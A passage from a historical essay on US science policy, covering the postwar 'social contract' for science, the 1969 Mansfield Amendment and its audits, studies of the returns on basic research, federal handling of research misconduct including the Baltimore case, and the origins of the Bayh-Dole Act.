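These duties are attractive, but the theory behind them has a serious problem. Shrader-Frechette feared that a majority could impose its own view of the common good, and wanted equal rights to protect everyone else. René von Schomberg of the European Commission doubted that citizens of a modern, pluralist society could agree on a common good at all. A contract has the advantage that the parties can have different goals as long as they agree on what each will do.

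History cannot settle the moral objection, but it would help to know whether scientists who think in terms of a contract take a narrower view of their duties than other scientists. Roy's bewildered colleagues took a narrow view without any contract in mind, so the metaphor is probably not the main cause of such views.

### The contract as a shield

Savage cared less about whether the contract had existed than about what scientists could do with the idea. In the letter, Savage distinguished a contract between equals from a covenant between unequals, such as the biblical one between God and the Israelites. The federal government is far more powerful than any university, but by speaking of a contract, scientists could claim some of the rights of an equal and object when politicians interfered for purely political reasons. Savage warned that if scientists gave up this language, the government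 might use its full powers over them.

Heather Douglas thinks the idea of a contract protected science by keeping the money coming and politicians away, but also let scientists avoid public concerns. In a 2025 interview with Margonelli, Douglas warned that a shield can turn into a weapon, and called the contract "a useful myth" that was "corrosive" for relations between science, politics and the public.

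Evidence that the contract shielded scientists would be a dispute in which they appealed to it and officials backed down for that reason. Savage credits the concept with contributing to scientists' freedom under federal grants but cites no such dispute. If the phrase became popular only around 1980, it cannot explain the freedom of the 1950s and 1960s, although the older belief in scientific autonomy might. Teich's remark about Congress also weakens the claim, since an appeal to a contract is unlikely to persuade people who have never heard of it. The idea may have done more to maintain scientists' confidence than to restrain politicians.

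### Who believed in the linear model?

According to Guston, the postwar government trusted science to be useful because it believed in the linear model. The historian David Edgerton challenged this in a 2004 essay, arguing that the linear model hardly existed as a theory anyone held. In his view, critics named it and gave it its simple form from about 1970 onward because they wanted something to argue against.

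In 2006, Benoît Godin, a historian of science statistics, described a longer and more gradual history of the model. In his account, natural scientists first linked basic research to applied research. Industrial researchers and business scholars then added development, and economists added production and the spread of new products. Godin argued that official statistics kept the model in use because governments continued to count research under these headings, whatever people thought of the theory.

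The best test is to look for officials before 1970 who described the whole sequence from basic science to useful technology and used it to justify a budget. Bush's report supports either reading. Spending is weaker evidence, but it fits Edgerton's doubts. In 1959–60 only about 8 percent of American research and development spending went to basic research, and the government paid for roughly half of that. A government that expected useful technology to follow automatically from basic science would have had less reason to spend so heavily on development.

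Edgerton's argument weakens Guston's account but does not refute it. Bush's looser argument, that some basic research was bound to prove useful, was enough to justify grants with no application in mind. It was too vague to determine how much basic research to fund or when to conclude that it had failed.

### The bargain and value-free science

Douglas has also argued, with the philosopher T. Y. Branch, that the postwar bargain shaped the philosophy of science. Margonelli quotes their claim that, under the contract, basic researchers were not responsible for the effects of their work on society. Douglas and Branch connect this to the value-free ideal, which holds that scientists should set aside social and ethical values when deciding whether the evidence supports a claim.

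The ideal faced a strong objection in the 1950s. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment. Wrongly declaring a drug safe could kill people, so a scientist should demand more evidence for that claim than for one about belt buckles.

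Carl Hempel answered in 1960 by separating applied from pure research. He argued that scientists doing applied work had to weigh the practical consequences of errors, but those doing pure research, with no application in mind, could consider only what would make knowledge more reliable, extensive and systematic. Douglas and Branch point out that this answer works only if basic researchers have no duty to think about how others may use their results. The physicist Percy Bridgman had defended that freedom in 1947, saying that such a responsibility would handicap the search for truth.

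The philosophers' texts show clearly that the value-free ideal relied on the division between pure and applied science, but not that the ideal came from the funding bargain. Scientists had been separating pure from applied work since the nineteenth century, long before the federal government paid for much of either, and Douglas and Branch acknowledge that the ideal played no central part in the postwar policy debates. The bargain probably made the older division more respectable by attaching money and institutions to it. It also gave basic researchers a practical reason to defend the division, because scientists who accepted responsibility for the uses of research would have found it harder to tell Congress that those uses were someone else's responsibility.

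## Congress asks for relevance: the Mansfield Amendment and after, 1965–1977

By the late 1960s, many members of Congress had come to believe that the uses of research were their concern. President John F. Kennedy had hinted at the change shortly before his death in 1963, when he told the National Academy of Sciences that "society, in extending support to science, must take account of its own needs". According to Mazuzan, the cost of the Vietnam War and new domestic programs then forced cuts in civilian research, and the NSF's budget stopped growing.

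The war also turned many students against military research on campus. Glantz and Albers (1974) recall in *Department of Defense R & D in the University* that opponents said scientists had a moral duty to refuse Pentagon money. Defenders replied that the Pentagon chose projects purely on scientific merit and that the researchers were only looking for the truth. That reply may have helped on campus, but it was awkward in Washington because funding science purely on merit was the NSF's job.

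### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969 Congress passed *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorized military spending for fiscal year 1970. Section 203 barred the Pentagon from spending that money on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield of Montana, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

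Mansfield objected to how much academic science the Pentagon paid for. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* quotes his figures for the 1970 budget request, in which the Pentagon would spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, against the NSF's $277 million. He wanted the Pentagon's support for academic research cut to a quarter of the NSF's by the middle of 1971, or about $69 million on his figures. Congress and the president could then decide whether civilian agencies should make up the difference. If they chose not to, Mansfield said, it "would not be a national calamity".

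John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, disputed the figures, which he said included a good deal of applied and classified work. He also argued that the Pentagon should stay in basic research because its research offices talked to scientists constantly, so they could pass on useful results early and change a program's goals. In his view, the NSF would be an ineffective middleman unless it took part in military briefings and laboratory visits.

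Foster's office had at first said that the law would require no new kind of review, since the Pentagon already funded only relevant research. Mansfield angrily replied that Congress did not enact "futile gestures". On December 2 the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, ordered project managers to explain in writing how each project related to a military function, and to end any project that did not. The Pentagon also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine doubtful cases. The Academy did not want to judge projects by their relevance to a mission instead of their scientific merit.

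If university researchers now described their work as militarily relevant, they might have to explain to militant students why they had been calling it "pure".

### How the Pentagon applied the test

Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to see what the Pentagon had done. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (GAO report B-167034, 1970) found that nobody had told reviewers what a "direct and apparent relationship" was. Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could pass if its manager used the right phrases.

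| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) | about $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) | about $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8%) | about $3.9 million |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | none |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | none |

Reviewers usually rejected a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because the work was too far from any application. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay on the grounds that most sailors did not stay in the service long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped research on the migration of whistling swans, which it had funded to prevent collisions with aircraft.

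Some of the rejected projects are good evidence that military money had once come with few conditions. The Army had supported one pure mathematics project for 15 years, at a cost of about $343,000. It had renewed the grant eight times, and GAO found no sign that anyone had considered the Army's needs any of those times.

The reviewers disagreed widely. In the Navy's general physics program, the scientific officers closest to the work rejected 5 of 200 projects, and their superiors raised the total to 47. A special committee rejected 88 Air Force astronomy projects, but the official in charge of laboratories reinstated 73 because the committee's members came from other fields and did not seem to know what the research could do for communications and surveillance. The delegation problem had recurred inside the Pentagon, because people close to a project understood its possible uses better than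 outsiders did but were also keener for it to continue.

ARPA judged relevance most generously. Its director told Congress that it had already reviewed all its projects for military value in 1967 and 1968, so the amendment only confirmed its practice. GAO's auditors were doubtful, especially about a project to build computer tools for behavioral scientists, which would cost a total of nearly $9.6 million. In its statement of relevance, ARPA suggested that these tools might help the Pentagon keep track of spare parts, plan airdrops of safe-conduct passes, and find out why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many enemy aircraft. A military use for the tools was easy to imagine, but GAO thought the NSF might be a more suitable sponsor.

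### What the amendment cut

In total, the services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. Of these, 220 involved fiscal 1970 money, amounting to $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the $379 million available for basic research. Most of the $8.8 million had already gone to the researchers or was paying for work in the military's own laboratories. The Pentagon canceled only $2.2 million of planned spending.

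These figures understate the loss, because the services paid for most projects a year at a time. The 72 Air Force projects that lost their 1970 money had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have continued to receive support. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects and then decided to phase out the program. The Navy dropped its programs in fundamental physics and elementary particles. Even so, the cuts were much smaller than Mansfield had wanted.

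More than nine in ten projects survived. This could mean that they were relevant or that their managers were good at describing them as relevant. Evidence on this comes from Stanford University, where Glantz, Albers and other investigators examined all 111 Pentagon contracts active on February 9, 1971, worth $14.1 million. They compared what professors had proposed with what military officials had written in their own files. The two accounts could differ sharply. In its file, the Army linked one semiconductor study to night-vision devices, but the scientist in charge protested that there was no connection.

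Even when a scientist described the work accurately, the Army could still have a reason to pay for it. The Navy supported a particle accelerator at Stanford although most of the physics had no apparent military use. It wanted the very cold refrigeration system the accelerator needed, which might lead to better shipboard radar and electronic warfare equipment.

Glantz and Albers concluded that the amendment made the Pentagon describe relevance more carefully but did not significantly change the research at Stanford. Most of the contracts were older than the amendment and already met its requirement. As critics of military research, Glantz and Albers had a motive for finding military purposes, but their explanation of how the Pentagon got what it wanted is convincing. The Pentagon received four to ten times as many proposals as it could fund, so it could let professors propose what they liked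 and pick the projects that suited it. Forman later made a similar argument about physics as a whole.

### The softer rule of October 1970

The strict test lasted less than eleven months. In October 1970 Congress passed *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which required only that the secretary of defense consider a project to have "a potential relationship to a military function or operation". The relationship no longer had to be "direct and apparent", the function no longer had to be "specific", and the head of the department spending the money would decide whether a project qualified.

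The same law declared that the government should spend more on basic research and that a larger share should go through the NSF. Mazuzan writes that Congress ordered the NSF to provide this research, but the clause expressed only "the sense of the Congress" and provided no money.

The softer rule lasted, and Congress wrote it into permanent law in 1988, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2011). The version in force in February 2026 is looser still. It requires only that the secretary of defense or the secretary of a military department consider a project "of potential interest" to the Defense Department. In 1980 George Gamota, a Pentagon research director, was already telling academics that the amendment had "absolutely not" stopped the department from supporting basic research. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), an article in an antiwar scientists'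 magazine, quotes these remarks as proof that officials had gradually weakened the reform.

### The wider retreat from university research

Military support for university research nevertheless collapsed in the 1970s. The timing suggests that the amendment, which people often blame, was only part of the cause. Science for the People puts the peak of the Pentagon's spending on basic research in 1965–66, about four years before the amendment, and says that spending had fallen by nearly half in real terms by the mid-1970s. In fiscal 1970 the Pentagon had to make a separate cut of 13 to 15 percent in basic and applied research. One of Foster's deputies correctly told Physics Today that Section 203 would cost less than that.

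The amendment may still have had a larger effect than the audit could measure. GAO counted the projects that reviewers rejected, but it could not count proposals that scientists never submitted because they expected a refusal, or that managers turned away to avoid trouble with Congress. The softer 1970 law would not necessarily have reassured either group.

The best evidence on the consequences covers the Pentagon's whole retreat from university research. *Retreating from Science*, a July 2026 working paper by Gross, Sampat and Zhang, reports that the Pentagon's funding of this research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered, and attributes the fall to political pressures. Before 1970 the Pentagon had been the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. After the cuts there were fewer university scientists, fewer new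 PhDs and less published research.

Gross and his co-authors also compared the careers of early-career scientists who had Pentagon funding in 1970 with those of their peers. The funded scientists were more likely to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some of this difference may predate the cut, because scientists who worked with the military may have been closer to industry from the start. But the losses in PhDs and research output also suggest that the cut had an effect, and one that large probably pushed at least some scientists out.

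Some of the scientists who moved became more likely to patent. But Gross and colleagues find that, overall, the Pentagon's cuts appear to have reduced science-based invention in the related technologies and narrowed the American lead in fields the Pentagon had once driven. Fewer PhDs also went to work for the defense industry, which hurt the military.

These results count against Mansfield's hope that civilian agencies could take over the Pentagon's research funding without much harm. The NSF's budget grew from a little over $400 million in 1969 to $650 million when its director left in 1972, but the increase either was too small to replace the Pentagon's money or went to different fields and people.

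In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defense patents that drew on science rose at first and then fell for a long time. An official who checked after only a few years might have concluded that cutting university research helped weapons development.

### Three attempts to measure whether basic research pays

The same difficulty with timing had already produced a public quarrel. In the mid-1960s the Pentagon ran Project Hindsight to learn what it had gained from its spending on research. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military systems and identified about 700 advances, which they called "events," that had made the systems better than their predecessors. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in 1967 that 91 percent of the events were technology and 9 percent were science. Only two events, or 0.3 percent, came from research with no practical aim.

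University scientists were alarmed, and the NSF paid for a study of its own. The IIT Research Institute in Chicago published it in 1968 as TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder, and found that about 70 percent of the key events were "nonmission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge.

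The medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a third study in 1976. They asked physicians to choose the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, took the top ten, and, with the help of consultants, traced them back to 529 key articles.

| Study | Starting point | How far back it looked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 military systems | About 20 years | 0.3% of events came from undirected science |
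| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | About 50 years | About 70% of events were nonmission research |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% of key articles had no clinical aim, and 62% were basic research |

Different time windows explain much of the gap between the findings of Hindsight and TRACES. In TRACES, nonmission research was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, mostly outside the period Hindsight covered. A 20-year limit would have removed much of the evidence for basic research from TRACES too. Sherwin and Isenson knew that the weapons they studied depended on older science, such as classical mechanics and thermodynamics, but their method did not count it.

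The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight went by the motive for doing it, while Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it investigated how something in the body worked, even when the researcher had a patient's disease in mind. The 41 percent is therefore the fairer figure to compare with Hindsight's.

The choice of cases probably also helped each sponsor. A new weapon usually improves on an old one, so most of the changes will be in engineering. The electron microscope was an obvious choice for anyone hoping to trace an invention back to physics.

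None of the three studies could show whether basic research was a good investment, because they all began with successes and worked backward, leaving out the research that led nowhere. Measuring the return on basic research would require following every grant in a set forward, perhaps for 30 years, which was longer than Congress would wait. Together, the studies do suggest that a funder who wants better equipment within ten years should pay for directed work, but will eventually run short of new science if all other funders do the same.

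### The NSF turns to applied research

In 1968, after a review begun in 1965, Congress amended the NSF's charter with a bill from Representative Emilio Daddario and Senator Edward Kennedy. The NSF could now fund applied research, and the law named the social sciences as a field it could support. Kilgore had wanted both in 1945. The amendment also tightened political control. Congress would review the NSF's programs and authorize its budget every year, and the president would appoint the deputy director and four assistant directors.

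The NSF began cautiously, with a $6 million program for research on social problems that still relied on scientists to propose the projects. After two years, the White House budget office offered William McElroy, the NSF's director, another $100 million for the agency if it produced a major program of applied research on national problems. The NSF would also have to phase out its grants for building up universities and much of its work in education.

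About half the new money was for applied research, and the rest, roughly $50 million, was to help the NSF with its added responsibilities under the Mansfield Amendment. That sum was more than five times the 1970 funding for the projects the services had disqualified. The budget office seems to have been planning for a much larger military withdrawal from research funding than Section 203 had directly caused.

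The applied program became Research Applied to National Needs (RANN), which received nearly $500 million before it ended in 1978. The NSF organized it around problems such as pollution, energy and transportation instead of scientific disciplines, and managed it by different rules from its other grants. Most of the NSF's staff and its governing board feared that RANN would take money from basic science. McElroy and his successor, Guyford Stever, answered that much of RANN's budget paid for basic research in support of the applied projects, but they did not persuade the most determined critics. In 1975 the NSF began to break up RANN, moving parts of it into the ordinary disciplines and much of its energy work to a new federal energy agency.

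RANN was a fair test of whether the NSF could direct research toward public problems, but the agency's people never much wanted it to succeed. Mazuzan credits the program with anticipating the NSF's efforts a decade later to connect universities with industry.

### Congress looks at individual grants

Relations between scientists and the White House also worsened. Some of President Richard Nixon's science advisers opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and an antimissile system, and some publicly dissented over Vietnam. In 1973 Nixon abolished the White House science office and accepted the resignations of the whole advisory committee. His administration defended the change by saying that the old advisers had been accountable only to themselves and the specialists they represented. Truman had objected to Bush's part-time board for much the same reason.

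The sharpest conflict in Congress began over "Man: A Course of Study", an NSF-funded course that taught fifth graders about human behavior. By 1975 more than 1,700 schools were using it. Representative John Conlan of Arizona charged that it distorted family values. That April, Representative Robert Bauman of Maryland proposed requiring the NSF to get Congress's approval before making grants. The House narrowly passed the Bauman amendment, but it was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

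The amendment would have taken back much of the authority Congress had delegated in 1950. Members could hardly have judged thousands of proposals on their merits. Instead, they would have looked at titles and summaries and stopped whatever seemed foolish or offensive, and scientists would soon have learned to choose titles that didn't attract attention.

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin applied similar pressure without legislation. In March 1975 he began giving a monthly Golden Fleece award for what he considered wasteful public spending. The first went to the NSF for funding an $84,000 study of romantic love. Many later awards had nothing to do with science, but research grants were easy targets because a short description could make them sound absurd.

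One of the early awards went to the agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson, a behavioral scientist who studied aggression in monkeys, partly by measuring how they clenched their jaws. NASA and the Navy had a practical reason to fund this work, since their crews lived for long periods in cramped quarters. Hutchinson sued Proxmire for libel. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional protection for speech in Congress did not cover a senator's press releases and newsletters, and Proxmire later settled the case for $10,000 and a public apology.

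## Misconduct cases and the end of self-regulation, 1974–2026

In the 1970s Congress argued over whether research was useful and mostly assumed it was honest. But about a dozen cases of misconduct became public between 1974 and 1981, according to the Office of Research Integrity, the federal office that now oversees such cases. Four cases, all in medical research, made headlines in 1980. *Congressional Activities Regarding Misconduct and Integrity in Science* (Gold, 1993) describes a cancer researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital who admitted making up data. Another man had invented his medical credentials and allegedly plagiarized almost 60 papers while working at half a dozen American research centers.

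### Gore's hearing and the claim that science corrects itself

In 1981 Representative Albert Gore of Tennessee held the first congressional hearing on scientific misconduct. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, testified that the press had "grossly exaggerated" the problem. He said misconduct did no lasting harm because science worked in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode" that made detection inevitable. His argument was almost unchanged from the theory of Polanyi and Conant in the 1930s.

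Two journalists at the hearing, William Broad and Nicholas Wade, reported that Gore and the other members were first amazed and then angry. A bribery scandal had just forced Congress to examine its own conduct, and now another profession seemed to deny it had a problem. The members also saw that a new case every few months could ruin the public's trust in science, no matter how few scientists cheated.

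Later evidence counts against Handler. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) cites a study of 40 notorious cases from 1974 to 2012. Whistleblowers exposed about half of them, while peer review and failed attempts to repeat the work exposed only a few. Scientists seldom repeat published work because they get little credit for it. Notorious cases are not a random sample, however, and scientists may quietly abandon a result they can't reproduce without ever calling it fraud. Science may therefore be better at discarding false results than at catching the people who invented them. That would somewhat reassure other scientists, but it would reassure the government less, because it would still be funding the people who committed fraud.

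Gore's committee decided to wait and see. Congress then passed a bill requiring universities to deal with allegations, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it in 1984. He vetoed a similar bill in 1985, complaining of "undue political control" over research, and Congress overrode that veto in November. The law required any institution that wanted federal health research money to assure the government that it had a process for reviewing reports of fraud, and to notify the government of any substantial investigation. Congress borrowed the idea from the local boards that already approved research on human subjects. NIH didn't issue the final regulation until August 1989, and the delay helped convince members of Congress that the agency wasn't taking misconduct seriously.

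### The Baltimore case

The best-known case of the period began with a paper in the journal Cell in April 1986. Two laboratories at MIT reported that putting an antibody gene from one strain of mouse into another changed the antibodies the second strain made from its own genes. Thereza Imanishi-Kari, who ran one of the laboratories, was responsible for most of the disputed work, which used chemical tests to identify the antibodies. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, ran the other.

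Margot O'Toole had joined Imanishi-Kari's laboratory for a year to extend the findings. In May 1986 she found 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper. According to *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), the Departmental Appeals Board decision that eventually settled the case, she did not yet suspect fraud and wanted to keep the matter among friends. Immunologists at Tufts University who knew both women went over the data with Imanishi-Kari and were satisfied. Herman Eisen, a senior MIT scientist, then heard O'Toole's objections and concluded that the dispute was of a kind "not uncommon in science" and that more work and debate would resolve it.

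The accusation against the Cell paper reached Congress through Walter Stewart and Ned Feder, two NIH scientists who also studied misconduct. They had already analyzed the publications of John Darsee, a cardiologist who had fabricated data at Emory and Harvard, and argued that his co-authors and reviewers should have noticed. In April 1988 they testified about the Cell paper before a subcommittee led by Representative John Dingell of Michigan, who later investigated Stanford's overhead charges. Two months after testifying, they became advisers to the subcommittee and helped investigate the accusation they had helped bring.

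In January 1989 a panel of three scientists told NIH that the paper needed corrections but that they had found no misconduct. Dingell held another hearing that May, and NIH reopened its investigation. At the subcommittee's request, the Secret Service examined the laboratory notebooks, comparing inks, paper and radiation-counter printouts. According to Taubes's *Busting the Busters*, it concluded that Imanishi-Kari had apparently pasted in old printouts to cover for experiments she had never done. A draft report finding her guilty leaked to the press in March 1991. Baltimore retracted the paper, later withdrew the retraction, and had to give up the presidency of Rockefeller University, although *The Baltimore Case*, in the London Review of Books, notes that he never faced formal charges.

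In October 1994 the Office of Research Integrity charged Imanishi-Kari with 19 counts of misconduct and proposed barring her from federal money for ten years. She appealed. At the hearing, which began in June 1995, she could cross-examine the witnesses against her for the first time. The appeals panel of two departmental officials and an outside scientist went through more than 70 notebooks and ruled on June 21, 1996, that the office had not proved any of its charges.

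Imanishi-Kari had organized her data over several months and put the pages into the main notebook much later. The Secret Service had assumed that the notebook was a running record of experiments, so it found pages that seemed out of sequence suspicious. The statistical evidence was no stronger. One of the government's two statisticians testified that statistics alone would not have led him to find fabrication. The panel also couldn't see a motive, because most of the challenged data never appeared in the paper and much of it was too messy to help the authors. A government expert had said that people who fake experiments usually produce overly clean data.

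One of the Secret Service examiners also kept poor records. He testified that he could interpret his own worksheets but that nobody else should try. The panel did not hold this against his results, but used it to show how opaque anyone's experimental records can be to an outsider. This is a small example of the delegation problem.

The panel did call the Cell paper "rife with errors of all sorts" and said that no hearing could completely rule out wrongdoing. The historian Daniel Kevles interviewed more than 70 people for a book on the case and concluded that Imanishi-Kari was innocent, according to MIT Technology Review.

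Informal self-regulation worked better in this case than its critics expected. The scientists at Tufts and MIT reached much the same conclusion as the appeals panel, ten years earlier and at almost no cost. But they were judging a colleague, and in the Tufts group's case a friend, so outsiders had no way to tell a fair hearing from a cover-up. O'Toole had trouble finding another research job, which gave others little encouragement to raise doubts. The theory of self-correction also depends on scientists repeating each other's experiments. Imanishi-Kari had offered to let doubters repeat hers in her laboratory, but as far as the panel knew, no one accepted.

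Government investigation did worse. It was slow and expensive, and its finding collapsed when the accused could answer it. Errors of that kind affect whether an audit is worthwhile. In the earlier hypothetical example, when 10 percent of projects were bad, a perfect audit cost 5 per project and prevented an average loss of 10. But if the audit also condemns 2 percent of the honest projects, and each wrongful finding does 300 worth of damage, errors add 5.4 per project (0.9 × 0.02 × 300). The audit then costs 10.4 to save 10, and the funder would do better to trust everyone.

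### The integrity offices and the definition of misconduct

The government changed the offices that handled the Baltimore case while it was still under way. Under pressure from Dingell, NIH's director created the Office of Scientific Integrity in March 1989. Critics thought the office overzealous and compared its investigators to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent films, according to the National Research Council's *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002). The next NIH director, Bernadine Healy, told Dingell's subcommittee that she doubted the office's fairness. Dingell replied that she had made a mockery of its independence.

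In May 1992 the health department merged NIH's misconduct office with a second office that reviewed its work, and placed the new Office of Research Integrity outside NIH. The move made sense because an agency may be reluctant to find fraud in a project it chose and paid for. Later that year accused scientists gained the right to a hearing. The panels that heard these appeals soon made misconduct harder to prove by requiring the office to show that a scientist had intentionally broken the standards of the time. They overturned two prominent findings in 1993, and the office dropped its case against the AIDS researcher Robert Gallo.

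The definition of misconduct changed too. The 1989 regulation covered fabrication, falsification, plagiarism and "other practices that seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept. The last phrase was controversial, and it is easy to see why, because an original method may also deviate from common practice. In 1995 a federal commission proposed a different definition that would have included interfering with other people's research. The White House chose a narrower one in 2000, and it still applies across the government:

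- Fabrication means making up data or results.
- Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research.
- Plagiarism means using someone else's ideas, results or words without credit.

The accuser must show that the act departed significantly from accepted practice, that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the charge is more likely true than not. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count as misconduct.

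Universities conduct most misconduct investigations. If a first inquiry finds enough evidence for a full investigation, the university must tell the Office of Research Integrity, or the NSF's inspector general if the NSF funded the work. It must report again when the investigation ends. The Office of Research Integrity reviews the result, but it lost its fact-finding role in 1999, and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services now does any federal fact-finding in health research cases.

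The office's review can still add to a university's findings. *The Office of Research Integrity*, by the office's then director, Pascal, describes the case of Eric Poehlman, formerly of the University of Vermont. The office's staff reviewed the university's report, analyzed the data and added 20 findings of misconduct. Poehlman was sentenced to a year and a day in jail and paid the government $180,000.

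### Guston's thesis

According to David Guston, these offices mark the end of the social contract for science. From the 1980s, the government used them to monitor scientists' honesty, and it encouraged useful research by letting universities profit from patents. In Issues in Science and Technology, Guston argues that monitoring and incentives, which economists would recommend for any delegated task, replaced two "low-cost ideologies", self-regulation and the linear model. Earlier disputes over scientists' loyalty, the relevance of their work and the risks of genetic research had changed some procedures but had not weakened the government's trust in scientists.

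Guston calls the Office of Research Integrity a boundary organization, a body on the border between politics and science where scientists and nonscientists work together on something both sides need. The office's scientists, lawyers and educators reassure politicians that research is honest, which protects researchers from politicians who might otherwise investigate laboratories themselves. Guston calls this joint work collaborative assurance.

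Guston wanted more of it, and for purposes beyond detecting misconduct. One model was the Health Effects Institute, through which the government and the car industry jointly fund research on air pollution, since each might distrust a study the other had commissioned. Guston also favored more public participation in peer review, and "science shops" where local people help choose research problems and collect data.

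The Baltimore case fits this theory poorly. The integrity office based much of its case on the Secret Service analysis that Dingell's subcommittee had commissioned, so it did little to keep politics out of the laboratory. The office came closer to Guston's description after 1999, when it concentrated on education and on reviewing universities' work.

### Were there enough cases?

A dozen cases in about seven years would be a thin basis for a new federal system if there were no others. The Office of Research Integrity later made only 125 findings of misconduct between June 1992 and the end of 2001, or about 13 a year. NIH estimates that its grants support around 300,000 researchers, so there was roughly one finding a year for every 23,000 of them.

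Surveys suggest that the true number is far higher. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, pooled earlier surveys and found that about 2 percent of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. A survey of nearly 7,000 researchers in the Netherlands, published in 2022, used a technique that hid individual answers even from the people running it. It estimated that a little over 4 percent of researchers had engaged in fabrication in the previous three years, and a little over 4 percent in falsification. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

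Organized fraud also seems to be growing. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University estimated that suspected output from paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, was doubling every year and a half. The scientific literature as a whole takes about 15 years to double. Paper mills operate worldwide, so the estimate is only weak evidence about American grant holders.

Even by the lower survey figure, thousands of NIH's researchers would cheat at some point in their careers. Congress was therefore right to stop taking scientists' word about cheating, although it could not have known from the cases of 1980 how common it was. The system Congress built catches very few of these cheats. Whistleblowers remain essential, but they often get nowhere at first. In one analysis cited by the National Academies, the misconduct continued for some time after someone first reported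 it in 28 percent of cases.

### How much control universities kept

Universities kept most of the control, since they receive the allegations, appoint the investigators and write the reports. They also resisted further government requirements. In December 2000 the health department announced that everyone working on research it funded must be trained in responsible conduct. University associations had complained of "heavy-handed prescription", and in February 2001 the department suspended the policy after a House committee objected to the way it had been issued.

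Before the mid-1980s, a university could investigate in secret and never tell the agency that had paid for the work. The law now requires it to report, and a federal office can question its conclusions. Guston is right that the government no longer relies on trust alone, but "replaced" is too strong a word for what happened to self-regulation, because scientists still police one another under supervision.

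The latest federal rule, which the health department published in September 2024, keeps this arrangement. Universities have had to apply the rule to new allegations since January 1, 2026. Mohseni (2026), in *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct*, calls it the first major update since 2005. Universities still find misconduct, or at least bad data, on their own. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *University probe leads to retraction of four neural tube studies* (2026) reported that an internal investigation at the University of Maryland had found duplicated images and other problems in the four papers.

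### The Gold Standard Science order

President Donald Trump made a much sharper break on May 23, 2025, when he signed an executive order called Restoring Gold Standard Science. It lists nine qualities that federal agencies should expect of science, including reproducible results, candor about error and uncertainty, and unbiased peer review. Each agency must put a senior appointee in charge of alleged violations, with a process for correcting scientific information and referring employees for discipline. The order also told agencies to undo the Biden administration's changes to their scientific integrity policies.

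Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. Few of the order's critics disliked the nine qualities, and one critic, the psychologist Brian Nosek, had spent years campaigning for reproducible research. They feared that political appointees would use these standards to discredit findings the administration disliked. Almost any study has some uncertainty, and some of the most important studies, such as those that follow people for decades or record a rare disaster, are very hard to repeat.

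The 2025 order can be defended on the same grounds as Truman's 1947 veto. Agencies base costly regulations on research, and the public should be able to hold someone responsible for its quality. But Truman wanted officials to decide how to spend money after hearing scientists' advice, which is different from letting them correct the science. The misconduct rules exclude honest error and differences of opinion, and the appeals panel cleared Imanishi-Kari partly because so much of the dispute was about interpretation. The order gives appointees a say in those questions, including whether a scientist has been candid enough about uncertainty.

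## The Bayh-Dole Act and the commercial case for university research, 1980–2026

Alongside the misconduct offices, Guston described a second change, the reward for useful research that came with the Bayh-Dole Act of December 1980. The Act lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the patents on inventions they make with federal money. It also settled, largely in Bush's favor, his patent dispute with Kilgore, which the 1950 law had left open.

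### Why Congress changed the rules

In the late 1970s the American economy was growing slowly, and Congress worried that foreign companies, above all Japanese ones, were overtaking American industry. The government owned about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them. Supporters of the Bayh-Dole bill saw these as inventions that taxpayers had paid for and nobody was using. Each agency had its own rules on ownership, and a university that petitioned to own an invention could wait 18 months for an answer.

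The strongest case for change came from drug development. Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *Universities*, describe how drug companies in the 1960s refused to develop compounds from an NIH chemistry program because the agency restricted their exclusive rights. Testing a drug usually costs far more than finding a promising compound, and a company that pays for the tests doesn't want a competitor to sell the same drug afterward. NIH began using agreements that let universities own and license such compounds, but some were held up in review while Congress considered the Bayh-Dole bill.

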